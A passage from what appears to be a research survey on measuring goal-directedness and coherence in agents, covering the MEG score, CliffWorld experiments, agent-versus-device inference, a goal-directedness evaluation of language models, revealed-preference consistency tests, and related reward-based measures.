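| 0% | 0.69 |

The score measures how much evidence each move gives for the goal over pure chance. For the 80% mouse, a typical move multiplies the odds by about 1.2, so 20 moves favour the goal by about 47 to 1. For the perfect mouse, every move doubles the odds, so 20 moves favour the goal by more than a million to one.

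A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. Giving the score a minus sign when the agent does worse than chance would distinguish avoiding the cheese from seeking it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* mentions this option but uses the unsigned score for simplicity.

An agent can behave predictably and still score low for a particular goal. A mouse that always goes right finds the cheese only half the time, so the goal of getting cheese predicts its moves no better than a coin toss, and its score for that goal is zero. Its score for the goal of being on the right is 0.69.

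### Longer tasks

For a single decision, the most random policies all have the same form:

*m*(*d*|*o*) is proportional to exp(*β* × expected utility of *d* given *o*)

The number *β* measures how reliably the agent picks better actions. The agent chooses at random when *β* is zero, almost always takes the best action when *β* is high, and tends to take the worst when *β* is negative. The 80% mouse has a *β* of log 2.

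When an agent makes a series of decisions, the value of each action has to include what the agent can expect to gain afterwards. A computer can calculate these values by starting from the last decision and working backwards. It then compares the average utility of the resulting policy with that of the real agent, raising *β* if the real agent's average is higher and lowering *β* if it is lower. Predictive accuracy has only one peak as *β* varies, so repeating these steps leads to the right value.

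Fitting *β* also keeps the score from depending on the units of utility. If we doubled the utilities, so that getting the cheese was worth 2 and missing it −2, the fitted *β* would halve and the predictions would stay the same. With *β* fixed at 1, the average log-probability for a perfect mouse would rise from −0.13 to −0.018, even though its behaviour would be the same.

The score ranges from zero to the sum of log *k* over all decisions, where *k* is the number of options at each decision. An agent reaches the maximum if its policy is the single best or the single worst. A mouse that chooses between four directions ten times could score up to 13.9. Whether a score is high therefore depends on the size of the task.

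### Goals that the agent cannot affect

An agent's MEG score for a goal is zero if nothing it does affects that goal. Rajcic and Søgaard object that when there is no cheese in the maze, a mouse looking for cheese is indistinguishable from one wandering about. They accept that MEG is then zero, but point out that zero is also the highest score available, so every behaviour is equally goal-directed towards the missing cheese. They also imagine a maze in which a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Whether this mouse counts as seeking the black hole, they argue, depends on how one models its choices.

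If every policy leads to the same expected utility, the most random policy that achieves it is the uniform one, so the score is zero however one draws the diagram. This zero doesn't show that the mouse has no interest in black holes, because the mouse never had a chance to reveal one. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* recommends treating the score as the evidence that a set of variables provides, and a lack of evidence as inconclusive.

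### When the goal is unknown

Someone may suspect that a content recommender is trying to change its users' preferences but not know in which direction. They can then choose the variables the agent might care about, calculate MEG for every utility function over them, and take the highest score. For a mouse that either gets the cheese or doesn't, this means checking only three goals, since rescaling a utility function doesn't change its score. For more complicated variables, they can represent the utility function with a neural network and optimise it together with *β*. This search may miss the highest-scoring goal, so it gives only a lower bound on the true score.

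If the chosen variables include the agent's own actions, any agent that never acts at random gets the maximum score, as Shah's twitching robot would. MEG avoids this by scoring the agent only on the effects of its actions. For the same reason, scoring a language model on the text it produces would not be informative.

Leaving out a variable that a goal depends on can hide the goal. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch the cheese on half its trips and avoid it on the other half, and the robot always obeys. Its score for cheese alone is zero, because it gets the cheese half the time. Its score is 0.69 when the variables include both the cheese and the instruction.

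### Means that look like ends

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* proves a theorem about what it calls pseudo-terminal goals. Suppose an agent's decisions *D* can tell us nothing more about an outcome *T* once we know the value of some intermediate variables *S*. Then

MEG for *T* ≤ MEG for *S*

so the means looks at least as much like a goal as the end does. To prove this, give each value of *S* a utility equal to the average utility of the outcomes that follow from it. Every policy then has the same expected utility whether we score it on *S* or on *T*. Any prediction we can make from a goal about *T* is therefore also available from a goal about *S*, and taking the best of a larger set of predictions cannot lower the score.

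A means can score much higher than the end it serves. Suppose a mouse can go to any of three squares, two of which always contain cheese, and it always goes to the same one of those two. The goal of getting cheese predicts only that the mouse will pick one of the two, so it scores log ½ − log ⅓ = 0.41. The goal of being in that particular square predicts the choice exactly and scores −log ⅓ = 1.10. Yet the mouse may want only cheese and have settled on one way to get it. An experimenter could check by removing the cheese from that square, as in Kenton and colleagues' tests for ends and means.

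The theorem's condition excludes many ordinary means to a goal. When the cheese appears on a random side, a mouse that always follows it ends up on each side half the time. Its score for its own position is therefore zero, even though it can get the cheese only by being on the same side as the cheese. Position satisfies the condition when combined with the cheese's side, but not alone, because the cheese's side affects both the mouse's choice and whether it succeeds.

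Researchers do not have to watch an agent indefinitely to find evidence of a long-term goal. If today's actions affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, an agent with a high score for next week must have at least as high a score for tomorrow.

### Walking along a cliff

The paper's experiments use CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. An agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right corner without stepping on the cliff along the top row. The agent gains 10 points for each step in the goal square, loses 10 for each step on the cliff, and loses 1 for each step elsewhere. At each step, wind has a 30% chance of pushing the agent an extra square up, towards the cliff.

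In one experiment, the researchers made the task easier by extending the goal to two, three or four squares. They calculated the best policy for each version and scored it twice, once using the actual rewards and once using a neural network to search for the utility function that best predicted the agent's moves.

| Squares in the goal | MEG for the actual rewards | MEG for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
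| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

According to the paper, more policies do well on an easier task, so doing well is weaker evidence that the agent is trying to. This fits the large drop in the score from one square to three, but the score for the actual rewards rises again at four. The calculation involves no randomness, so the rise isn't due to chance, and the score must depend on more than how easy the task is.

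The best-goal scores stay high because the agent heads for the nearest part of the goal even when the goal is larger. A utility function that rewards only those nearest squares predicts the agent's path better than the actual rewards do. MEG therefore gives a higher score to a narrower goal than the one the researchers gave the agent, for the same reason that it gives a higher score to one particular square than to cheese in the three-square example. The search can also miss the highest-scoring goal. In the first row, the actual rewards score 37.8, so a perfect search should have found a goal that scores at least as much, but the search's average was only 34.3.

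In a second experiment, the agent took a random action some of the time.

| Share of random actions | MEG for the actual rewards | MEG for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores approach zero as the agent becomes more random, as they should. But even at 10%, the score for the actual rewards is only 2.4, although the agent acts optimally most of the time. A likely reason is that MEG is based on a model in which mistakes that lose a lot of reward are much rarer than those that lose little, whereas this agent is as likely to step off a cliff as to make a harmless detour. Only a low *β* makes its worst mistakes reasonably probable, but a low *β* also predicts its good moves badly. An agent's score can therefore be low because of the kind of mistakes it makes as well as the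 number.

### Agent or device

MEG compares a goal with pure chance, but behaviour can be far from random without having a goal. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compared goals with a stronger rival. They describe a system either as an agent, which tries to achieve something, or as a device, which responds to its inputs by a fixed rule. They start by giving each description a probability of one half, then use Bayes' rule to update on what the system does:

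P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) ÷ [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

They tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. If the triangle is an agent, it wants one of the balloons and usually takes a shortest path to it. If it is a device, its next move depends only on its last move and what is directly in front of it. There are about 10¹⁴ possible rules of this kind. Each number below is the negative logarithm of the probability that a description assigns to the triangle's moves, so a lower number means a better prediction.

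| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Changed course from one balloon to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

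When the triangle changed course, the agent description did well only because Orseau and colleagues allowed for occasional changes of goal. An agent with one fixed goal would have scored 92.1, and the triangle would have looked like a device. When the triangle moved at random, they calculated a 92% probability that it was a device. But a uniform guess between four directions would have scored 138.6, better than either description. The 92% therefore means only that the device description was less bad than the agent description. MEG avoids this problem by using a uniform guess as its baseline.

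The results also depend on which goals and rules one allows. Orseau and colleagues chose four goals by hand. If one allows every computer program as a device, some of those programs plan ahead to achieve goals, so describing an agent as a device adds only the length of the planning program to the description. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs that run for a long time, but they found that this could make everything look like an agent unless one also penalises goals. They accept that the probability is subjective and depends on what the observer already knows and can compute.

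### Separating goals from ability

MEG allows for imperfect agents, but it still gives them lower scores, however much they want to reach their goal. A chess beginner who loses to a grandmaster may be trying as hard as anyone to win. If a mouse with a blocked nose finds the cheese 60% of the time, its MEG is 0.02.

Changing the model's variables can sometimes correct this. Suppose a mouse finds cheese by smell, the smell points the right way 80% of the time, and the mouse always follows it. If we model the mouse as seeing the cheese, its score is 0.19. If we model it as observing only the smell, it always takes the best available action, and its score is 0.69. But this works only if we know what the mouse can smell, and it is harder for a skill such as planning.

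Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured ability separately. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate

goal-directedness = (actual − random) ÷ (full use of abilities − random)

where each term is an average performance on the task. Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the model can measure blocks well enough to build towers of 17 cm. If its towers are actually 16.5 cm tall, its goal-directedness is 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75. A clumsier model that could manage only 16 cm, and did, would score 1.

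To estimate what a model could achieve, Everitt and colleagues divided each task into smaller ones and tested the model on those separately.

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating the height of one block |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Listing arrangements, calculating their heights, picking the best |
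| Plan and execute | Do the same, and also build the towers | The same, plus building a given arrangement |
| Combined | Do the same, but measure the blocks first | All of the above |

Each measurement had a typical error of 10%, and a model could take any number of measurements. In the building tasks, there was a 20% chance at each step that a random action would replace the model's own, and a 20% chance that an irrelevant Wikipedia passage would appear. For the tower-building task, the researchers took the true heights of the blocks, added errors like those the model had made when estimating a single block, and chose the two that then seemed tallest. They repeated such simulations 10,000 times to estimate how well the model would do if it measured as carefully as it had for a single block.

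They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities, but still seemed to fall slightly short when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking any.

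The results also show that goal-directedness is different from skill. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a given arrangement, but did no better than other models when they also had to plan it, so they scored lower for goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash made mistakes when they had to plan and build, but scored very high because they made about as many mistakes when they only had to build.

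The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Everitt and colleagues also asked them to build a tower of 15 blocks, which fell down partway through, and recorded whether they tried again. Except for the Gemini models, models with higher scores were more persistent. This suggests that the score measures something about a model that carries over between tasks, although all the tasks involved stacking blocks.

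Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter. But even with encouragement, it performed well below what its measuring skills allowed.

A model might also do worse on a longer task because it loses track of a long conversation. To check this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the smaller tasks one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to organise the whole task themselves, so the length of the conversation was not the main cause. Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception in some conditions.

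Combining skills may itself be a skill. A model that measures carefully when asked to, but not when measuring is one step among several, may lack the ability to organise its work rather than the motivation to do it well. Everitt and colleagues reply that the models nearly always described the right approach, though they needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. Gemini 1.5 Pro's remark about taking more measurements supports this reply. But the models may also have been pursuing another goal. Developers often train models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which would discourage repeated measurement. A low score shows that a model did not use its full ability to pursue the goal in the prompt, but not whether it had a competing goal.

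These eight models are now old, and the study excluded models that reason at length before answering because they often invented the environment's replies. Its figures are therefore weak evidence about current systems, but the method can be applied to any model whose task can be divided into parts.

### Mistakes that follow from wrong beliefs

An agent may also fail because it is wrong about its surroundings. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, using GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The model received a complete map of a grid as text and had to move to a goal square one step at a time. It made more mistakes on larger grids and those with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not simply favouring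 certain directions.

Some grids contained a key. When the model needed the key to open a door, it reached the goal in every run. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learnt from its training data that keys matter in games. Its overall accuracy was still 97.2%, so a score based only on reaching the goal would barely have shown the key's influence.

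Arghal and colleagues then trained a second network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The reconstructions were about 70% to 75% accurate, and usually placed the model and the goal near their true positions. On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the reconstructed grid. They conclude that many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than from a lack of goal-directedness.

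The evidence for this is suggestive but not strong. Any inaccurate map would make some wrong moves right by chance. The true grid also matched more of the model's moves overall (about 87%) than the reconstruction did (82.5%). The researchers think this is because they reduced a blurred picture to one position for the model and one for the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the reconstruction did better than the true grid, but allowing more positions also makes more moves count as right.

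### Other situations and other agents

To calculate MEG, researchers need to know both what an agent did and what would have happened under other policies, which usually means being able to run those policies in the same environment. The calculation may be impractical for large problems. The published experiments used a 40-square grid and ran on a laptop.

Rajcic and Søgaard add that the calculation becomes intractable when agents respond to each other. When two mice compete for one piece of cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects it to do. One can simplify this by treating the second mouse's observed habits as part of the first mouse's environment, but the resulting score is valid only while those habits last. Rajcic and Søgaard also suggest that measuring ability separately, as Everitt and colleagues do, might help with the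 black hole case, where nothing the mouse does can affect the outcome. But in that case, full use of the mouse's abilities is no better than random behaviour, so the formula divides zero by zero.

Even for a single agent, the score depends on which situations it encounters. For example, two mice might behave identically in every situation except at the entrance to a maze. One turns left into a corridor where it can find cheese, and finds it. The other turns right into an empty room where its choices make no difference. The first gets a much higher score for cheese, although the second would have found the cheese just as reliably from the corridor.

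A goal that scores highly in one situation may also fail to predict behaviour in new ones. For the CoinRun agent, "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" would have scored about the same until Langosco and colleagues moved the coin. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* proposes calculating MEG under interventions like this, to separate goals that keep predicting behaviour from those that happen to fit it in one setting, but leaves this for future work.

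## Testing whether one goal can explain all of an agent's choices

MEG measures how well one goal predicts an agent's behaviour. A middling score can mean that the agent makes mistakes, or that it pursues different goals in different decisions. In related work, economists have long studied whether any single utility function could account for everything a shopper buys. Their method, revealed preference theory, goes back to Paul Samuelson's 1938 work. It needs only a record of prices and purchases, so researchers don't have to guess beforehand what the shopper wants.

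### Two baskets of fruit

Suppose apples cost €2 and pears €1 on Monday, and a shopper spends €10 on four apples and two pears. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and the shopper spends €10 on two apples and four pears.

| Basket | Cost on Monday | Cost on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| 4 apples and 2 pears | €10 (bought) | €8 |
| 2 apples and 4 pears | €8 | €10 (bought) |

On Monday, the shopper could have bought Tuesday's basket for €8 and spent the other €2 on an extra apple. If more fruit is always better, they must like Monday's basket more than Tuesday's. But on Tuesday, they could have bought Monday's basket for €8 and added a pear, so they must like Tuesday's basket more than Monday's. No utility function that increases with the amount of fruit can fit both purchases. The assumption that more fruit is better is necessary because a shopper who valued every basket equally could buy anything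 without contradiction.

With more purchases, a conflict can run through a chain. A shopper directly reveals a preference for basket A over basket B by buying A when B costs no more. If they also reveal a preference for B over C, they indirectly reveal one for A over C. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) covers chains of any length:

If a chain of preferences leads from A to B, then A must have cost at least as much as B when the shopper bought B.

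The fruit shopper breaks this rule, because Monday's basket was €2 cheaper than Tuesday's on the day they bought Tuesday's.

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a set of purchases fits some continuous and increasing utility function if and only if it satisfies the axiom, meaning that it contains no cycle of preferences in which at least one is strict (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024, *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*). A computer can therefore test the purchases by checking for cycles, without searching through possible utility functions.

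Many utility functions may fit the same purchases, so the theorem does not identify the shopper's. If any increasing function fits a finite set of purchases made at fixed prices, a concave one does too. Concave means, roughly, that each extra apple adds no more utility than the one before. We therefore cannot tell from such purchases whether the shopper's real utility function is concave.

### Measuring how badly choices conflict

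Almost everyone breaks the axiom occasionally, so economists use graded measures. Afriat's efficiency index, from 1972, ignores preferences that involve only small differences in cost. For a number *e* between 0 and 1, buying A counts as preferring it to B only if

cost of B ≤ *e* × amount spent on A

The index is the largest *e* at which the choices satisfy the axiom. For the fruit shopper, *e* = 0.9 sets the limit at €9. The other basket cost €8 each time, so the conflict remains. At *e* = 0.8 the limit is €8, so the shopper could afford the other basket but no extra fruit. Neither preference is then strict, and the index is 0.8. This means some utility function ranks each basket the shopper bought at least as high as every basket they could have bought with 80% of their budget. They behave as if willing to waste up to a fifth of it.

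The Houtman-Maks index, from 1985, is the size of the largest set of choices that a single utility function fits. Here it is one out of two, because each purchase is consistent on its own but the two conflict. Either purchase could be the one kept, so the index does not show which, if either, was a mistake. It also does not measure how large a conflict is. If the other basket had cost €9.90 each time, the efficiency index would have been 0.99, but the Houtman-Maks index would still have been one out of two.

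The efficiency index has the opposite weakness. One serious conflict can lower it more than many small ones, and it does not show which choices caused the conflict, as Choi and colleagues point out in the appendix to a large experiment on consistency. The economist Hal Varian addressed this by calculating a separate efficiency for each choice. Another measure is how much money a trader could extract from the shopper. A trader who could deal at either day's prices could buy both baskets for €8 each and sell them to the shopper for €10 each, making €4 from the shopper's €20, or 20%.

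### Catching random choosers

The fruit example is a poor test of whether someone has a goal, because a person buying at random would usually pass. Suppose they spend €10 each day and are equally likely to pick any mixture, including fractions of a fruit. Their purchases conflict only if they could have afforded each day's basket on the other day. For that, they must buy more than 3⅓ of a possible five apples on Monday and more than 3⅓ of a possible five pears on Tuesday. Each happens a third of the time, so the chance of a conflict is only one in nine.

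A change in income can make the test useless. If the shopper had €30 to spend on Tuesday and spent it all, every basket they could have bought would have been too expensive on Monday, so no choice could break the axiom. To interpret a high score, we therefore need to know how often random choices would fail the test, which economists call its power.

The experiment in *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2013) had enough power. It asked 1,182 Dutch adults to divide points between a blue account and a red one, 25 times each. The computer then picked one account, with equal chances, and only the points in that account counted. One randomly chosen round determined the person's pay. The exchange rate between the accounts changed from round to round. One round, for example, might allow up to 50 points in blue, up to 100 in red, or a mixture. The 25 rounds give 300 pairs of choices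 that might conflict, as well as longer chains of choices.

Choi and colleagues compared the participants with 25,000 simulated people who chose at random.

| | Dutch adults | Random choosers |
|---|---|---|
| Average efficiency index | 0.881 | 0.659 |
| Efficiency index above about 0.925 | More than half | About 5% |
| No conflicts at all | 22.8% | None |

The typical participant was therefore far more consistent than random choice would be, though not perfectly consistent. The average Houtman-Maks index was 22.4 choices out of 25. Varian suggested treating an efficiency index above 0.95 as close enough to maximising utility, and 45.2% of participants met that standard. This threshold is a convention and isn't derived from the theory.

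A person can get a perfect score and still choose badly. Someone who always puts every point in the blue account has an efficiency index of 1, because their choices fit a goal of maximising blue points. But each account is equally likely to count, so taking 50 points in blue is worse than taking 100 in red. To detect this, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of every choice, with the colours swapped, and tested all 50 choices together. Choosing 50 points in blue over 100 in red then conflicts with its mirror image, choosing 50 in red over 100 in blue. The average index fell from 0.881 to 0.733. Choi and colleagues also note that a person may be consistent because they follow a simple rule to avoid a complicated decision, and then their choices may not reveal their real preferences.

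Consistency may also depend on the setting. Choi and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the efficiency index was associated with 15% to 19% more household wealth, after adjusting for income, education and other differences. They took this as evidence of a general ability to make good decisions. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, tested this more directly with 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain. They calculated each customer's consistency from two years of meat and vegetable purchases, and again from 22 choices like those in the Dutch experiment. The two scores were uncorrelated on all four indices they used.

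In a second experiment, with 302 other customers, scores on three tasks involving risk, food and sharing money were moderately correlated. Chen and colleagues suggest that consistency is several skills rather than one. Supermarket purchases tended to be more random, and their consistency varied with the season, the time of day and discounts. A person's score in an experiment is therefore weak evidence of how consistent they will be elsewhere. The scores also do not show whether people pursue the same goal in an experiment as they do elsewhere, since someone could be perfectly consistent in each setting while wanting different things.

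### How many goals a policy fits

A mouse in a maze does not face prices, and each move affects which moves it can make next. Since some reward function makes any policy optimal, Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, measure how readily a policy arises from the pursuit of reward. They developed the idea in a project that the AI researcher Richard Ngo mentored. In its simplest form, the score is

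P(policy | someone draws rewards at random and finds the best policy for them) ÷ P(policy | someone draws every action at random)

A score above 1 means that a policy is more likely to come from pursuing some reward than from choosing actions blindly.

For example, suppose a mouse lives in two squares, left and right, and at each step can either stay or cross. It has four deterministic policies, and choosing an action at random for each square produces each policy a quarter of the time. If the squares' rewards are also random, the best policy is to go to the better square and stay there. Each square is the better one half the time, so each of these two policies scores 0.5 ÷ 0.25 = 2. A mouse that crosses at every step scores zero because that policy is never best.

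The result changes if the rewards belong to the four possible moves instead of the two squares. Crossing back and forth is then best whenever the average reward for the two crossings is higher than the reward for staying in either square. For a mouse that cares almost as much about distant rewards as immediate ones, this happens in 7/24 of draws, or about 29%.

| What the mouse does | Score if squares carry rewards | Score if moves carry rewards |
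|---|---|---|
| Goes to the left square and stays | 2 | 1.42 |
| Goes to the right square and stays | 2 | 1.42 |
| Crosses at every step | 0 | 1.17 |
| Stays wherever it starts | 0 | 0 |

So the same pacing mouse can look incoherent or slightly goal-directed, depending on what a goal is allowed to be about. Xu and Rivera also use a version that rewards only some moves and keeps the rewards for the rest at or near zero. They treat these sparse rewards as simpler goals, and expect policies that pursue them to plan further ahead.

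Larger problems have too many policies to count this way. A problem with ten states and four actions has about a million, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier instead. They generate equal numbers of policies by the two methods and train the classifier to estimate the probability *p* that a policy came from pursuing reward. By Bayes' rule, the score is *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). A policy for which *p* is 0.8 scores 4.

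The first test used 10,000 randomly generated problems with ten states and four actions. Taking the same action in the same state always had the same result, and every state had at least one action that left the agent where it was. The most useful clue for telling reward-pursuing policies from random ones was how often a policy stayed put, followed by how many other states the agent could reach from the states it visited. Policies that pursued rewards stayed put less often and could reach more states. The first pattern is expected, because a random policy gets stuck in at least a quarter of the states on average, whereas an agent pursuing reward stops only where stopping brings more reward. A simple statistical model did about as well as a small neural network.

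The method worked less well in other kinds of problem. When the results of actions were random and unstructured, the best policies for 10,000 random reward functions were spread almost evenly over the possible policies, so the classifier had little to learn from. The clues that separated reward-seeking policies from random ones in the ten-state problems were also not enough to separate policies for sparse rewards from those for rewards on every move.

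Xu and Rivera next used a standard computer game in which a taxi collects and delivers a passenger, with 500 states and six actions. They could no longer calculate the best policies, so they trained 50 policies on sparse random rewards and 50 on random rewards for every state. Their classifiers learnt to tell these apart. But the classifiers labelled policies trained on the game's own reward as coming from rewards on every state, even though that reward is fairly sparse. Xu and Rivera suggest this is because the taxi can earn its large reward only once, whereas an agent with random rewards can collect them repeatedly by circling. They call these tests inconclusive. They also trained classifiers on a language model's internal activity rather than its behaviour.

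Nobody has a set of policies whose goal-directedness is already known. A classifier trained on policies from two procedures may learn to detect any difference between those procedures, including how long each policy was trained.

### Checking for a long-term goal one step at a time

In *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (2024), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth restricts the possible goals much further. He considers agents that care only about how things stand at the end. If such an agent plans well, the value of each state must equal the value of the best state it can reach next:

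value now = highest expected value that any available action leads to

This is a version of the Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the values of the states that follow it. The usual version adds the reward for the current step, which Wentworth sets to zero.

His example is a game in which a player has ten turns to change a number between 0 and 99, and only the final number earns points. Suppose that from 23 the player can move to 22, 23, 25 or 70. The value of having 23 after five turns must then equal the highest value among those four numbers after six turns. If a player's notes list the four values as 10, 12, 15 and 40, but list 55 for 23 after five turns, the notes are inconsistent. An observer can see this from those five entries alone, without knowing which final numbers earn points, because the equation holds whatever the player is aiming for.

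An observer who sees only an agent's choices can ask whether any set of values would satisfy the equation and explain those choices. Wentworth describes an agent that picks a cookie over pizza, pizza over a carrot, and a carrot over a cookie. No set of values explains these choices, because the cookie would need a higher value than itself. GARP forbids the same kind of cycle. The observer also has to exclude the case in which everything has equal value, since an indifferent agent may do anything. Wentworth suggests either requiring agents to choose at random between equally good options or ignoring sets of values that are all equal.

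The mouse that crosses at every step also fails this check, because it treats the right square as better when it leaves the left one, and the reverse when it crosses back. But its behaviour makes sense if it enjoys crossing. The check therefore tests only for goals about where things end up.

Wentworth accepts this restriction because, if rewards along the way were allowed, they could account for anything an agent does. But a commenter on his post objects that the restriction leaves out much of what people want. For example, someone may want to get out of debt eventually and also to act honourably at every step, and could fail the check while pursuing both aims sensibly.

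Xu and Rivera used this definition to test their taxi classifiers. They changed 70 to 80 actions in trained policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops, which no long-term goal could explain. The classifiers rated the damaged policies about as highly as the originals. Xu and Rivera took this as strong evidence that the classifiers were measuring something else, such as how often a policy stays put.

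Xu and Rivera also measured how far a taxi agent's values were from satisfying Wentworth's equation, and found that the gap grew as the agent trained. This does not count against the equation, which assumes no payoffs along the way, because the taxi game has a payoff at every step. An agent that has learnt the game correctly should have a gap equal to that payoff, which is a loss of 1 for most moves, whereas an untrained agent that gives every state a value of zero would have no gap. The result supports their more modest conclusion that assuming no payoffs along the way is a strong restriction. Wentworth's version is also all-or-nothing. He expects that an agent will not come close to maximising any long-term goal if it does not even roughly satisfy the equation, but he does not work out how to measure this.

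### One goal or several

The result of any of these tests depends on how one describes the outcomes. Choi and colleagues observe that choices can conflict because people make mistakes or use shortcuts, but also because the data leave out something that affects what they want. Suppose the fruit shopper bought Monday's basket for themselves and Tuesday's for their mother, who prefers pears. Four apples for the shopper and four apples for the mother are then different outcomes, so the two purchases no longer conflict.

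Adding the mother to the description seems reasonable, but adding details in this way can make any behaviour look consistent with a single goal. If the description of a basket includes the date, no two purchases involve the same outcomes, so even a random shopper passes the test. If experimenters decide what counts as an outcome before they see the choices, they cannot add details afterwards to remove a conflict.

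An agent can also pass such a test while pursuing different goals in different decisions. For example, Mr Jones might water his lawn to make the grass green but mow it to annoy his neighbour. A utility function that adds the greenness of the grass to the neighbour's annoyance could fit everything he does, and his efficiency index would be 1. But he would not be fully coherent under MacDermott and colleagues' proposal. The economists' test shows that one overall goal could explain his choices, but it doesn't show which part of that goal matters at each decision.

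A failed test is just as hard to interpret. A shopper might make 20 purchases for themselves during the week and five for their mother on Sundays. An experimenter who doesn't know about the mother would test all 25 together, and might find that the largest consistent set contains 20. Someone with a single goal who made five careless purchases could get the same score. Varian's separate efficiencies might show that the Sunday purchases are the odd ones, but they would not show what the shopper wanted on Sundays.

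The experimenter could test the Sunday purchases on their own to see whether they fit a second goal. But five purchases make only ten pairs, compared with 300 among all 25, so random purchases would be much more likely to pass. To find out whether the shopper has a separate goal on Sundays, the experimenter would need to watch many more Sundays, preferably with prices that make different goals lead to different purchases.

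## Comparing the goals inferred at different decision nodes

To find out whether Mr Jones waters and mows for the same reason, we need to infer a goal from each decision separately and then compare the two. The 2023 proposal requires this comparison because it treats coherence as the similarity of an agent's goals at different decision nodes. MacDermott and colleagues were thinking of long projects, and asked why governments can build infrastructure over decades when the language agents of the time, such as AutoGPT, soon veered off course. Xu and Rivera describe a slightly different use of the word, where coherence is roughly an agent's ability to pursue a goal without contradicting itself. That is closer to what the economists' tests measure.

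A single choice between left and right is very little evidence about a goal, so the experimenter has to repeat each choice many times and vary what it leads to. They also have to allow for what the agent will do later. Suppose someone locks away next month's savings because she expects that she would otherwise spend them on payday. She is acting to save, but locking the money away would be pointless if she were going to save it on payday anyway. It therefore makes sense to treat the agent's behaviour at its other decisions as a fixed part of the environment when estimating the goal behind one decision.

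### Comparing what each decision responds to

An experimenter can apply the proposal by trying the same interventions on every decision and comparing the lists of those that have an effect. Suppose the experimenter makes ten changes to Mr Jones's world. His watering rule responds to four of them and his mowing rule to three, and two of the changes affect both. Five changes affect at least one rule, so the overlap is 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4. If we also counted the five changes that affect neither rule as agreement, the score would be 0.7, and trying 90 more irrelevant changes, such as repainting the shed, would raise it to 0.97. Irrelevant changes don't alter the overlap, but it still depends on which other changes the experimenter tries, because ten versions of the same change would count ten times.

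These lists also mix ends with means. Watering depends on the pressure in the hose and mowing on the sharpness of the blades, even if Mr Jones does both to keep the grass green. The tests for terminal arrows in Kenton and colleagues remove such differences. Their grouping step then gives a yes-or-no version of the measure, in which two decisions go together if terminal arrows connect them to a shared utility. This is why the procedure counts a robot and the person it assists as one agent.

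The grouping step can also separate decisions that have the same goal. Suppose a mouse chooses between two squares in the morning and again in the afternoon, with a new piece of cheese each time. If the model has one variable for the morning's cheese and another for the afternoon's, no terminal arrows connect the two choices. The procedure then finds two agents, even if the mouse goes for the cheese both times. Kenton and colleagues accept such results as a simplifying assumption, because no experiment could show whether one agent or two made decisions that are independent of each other.

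If the model instead has a single variable for the total amount of cheese, both choices connect to it and the procedure finds one agent. It would find one agent even if the mouse sought cheese in the morning and avoided it in the afternoon. The arrows are the same for seeking and avoiding, but reward functions can distinguish them.

### Removing harmless differences

Two reward functions can look very different and still describe the same goal. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) compares reward functions in three steps. It first canonicalises each function, replacing it with a standard version shared by all functions that differ only in harmless ways. It then normalises that version, dividing it by its overall size so that units don't matter. Finally, it measures the distance between the results.

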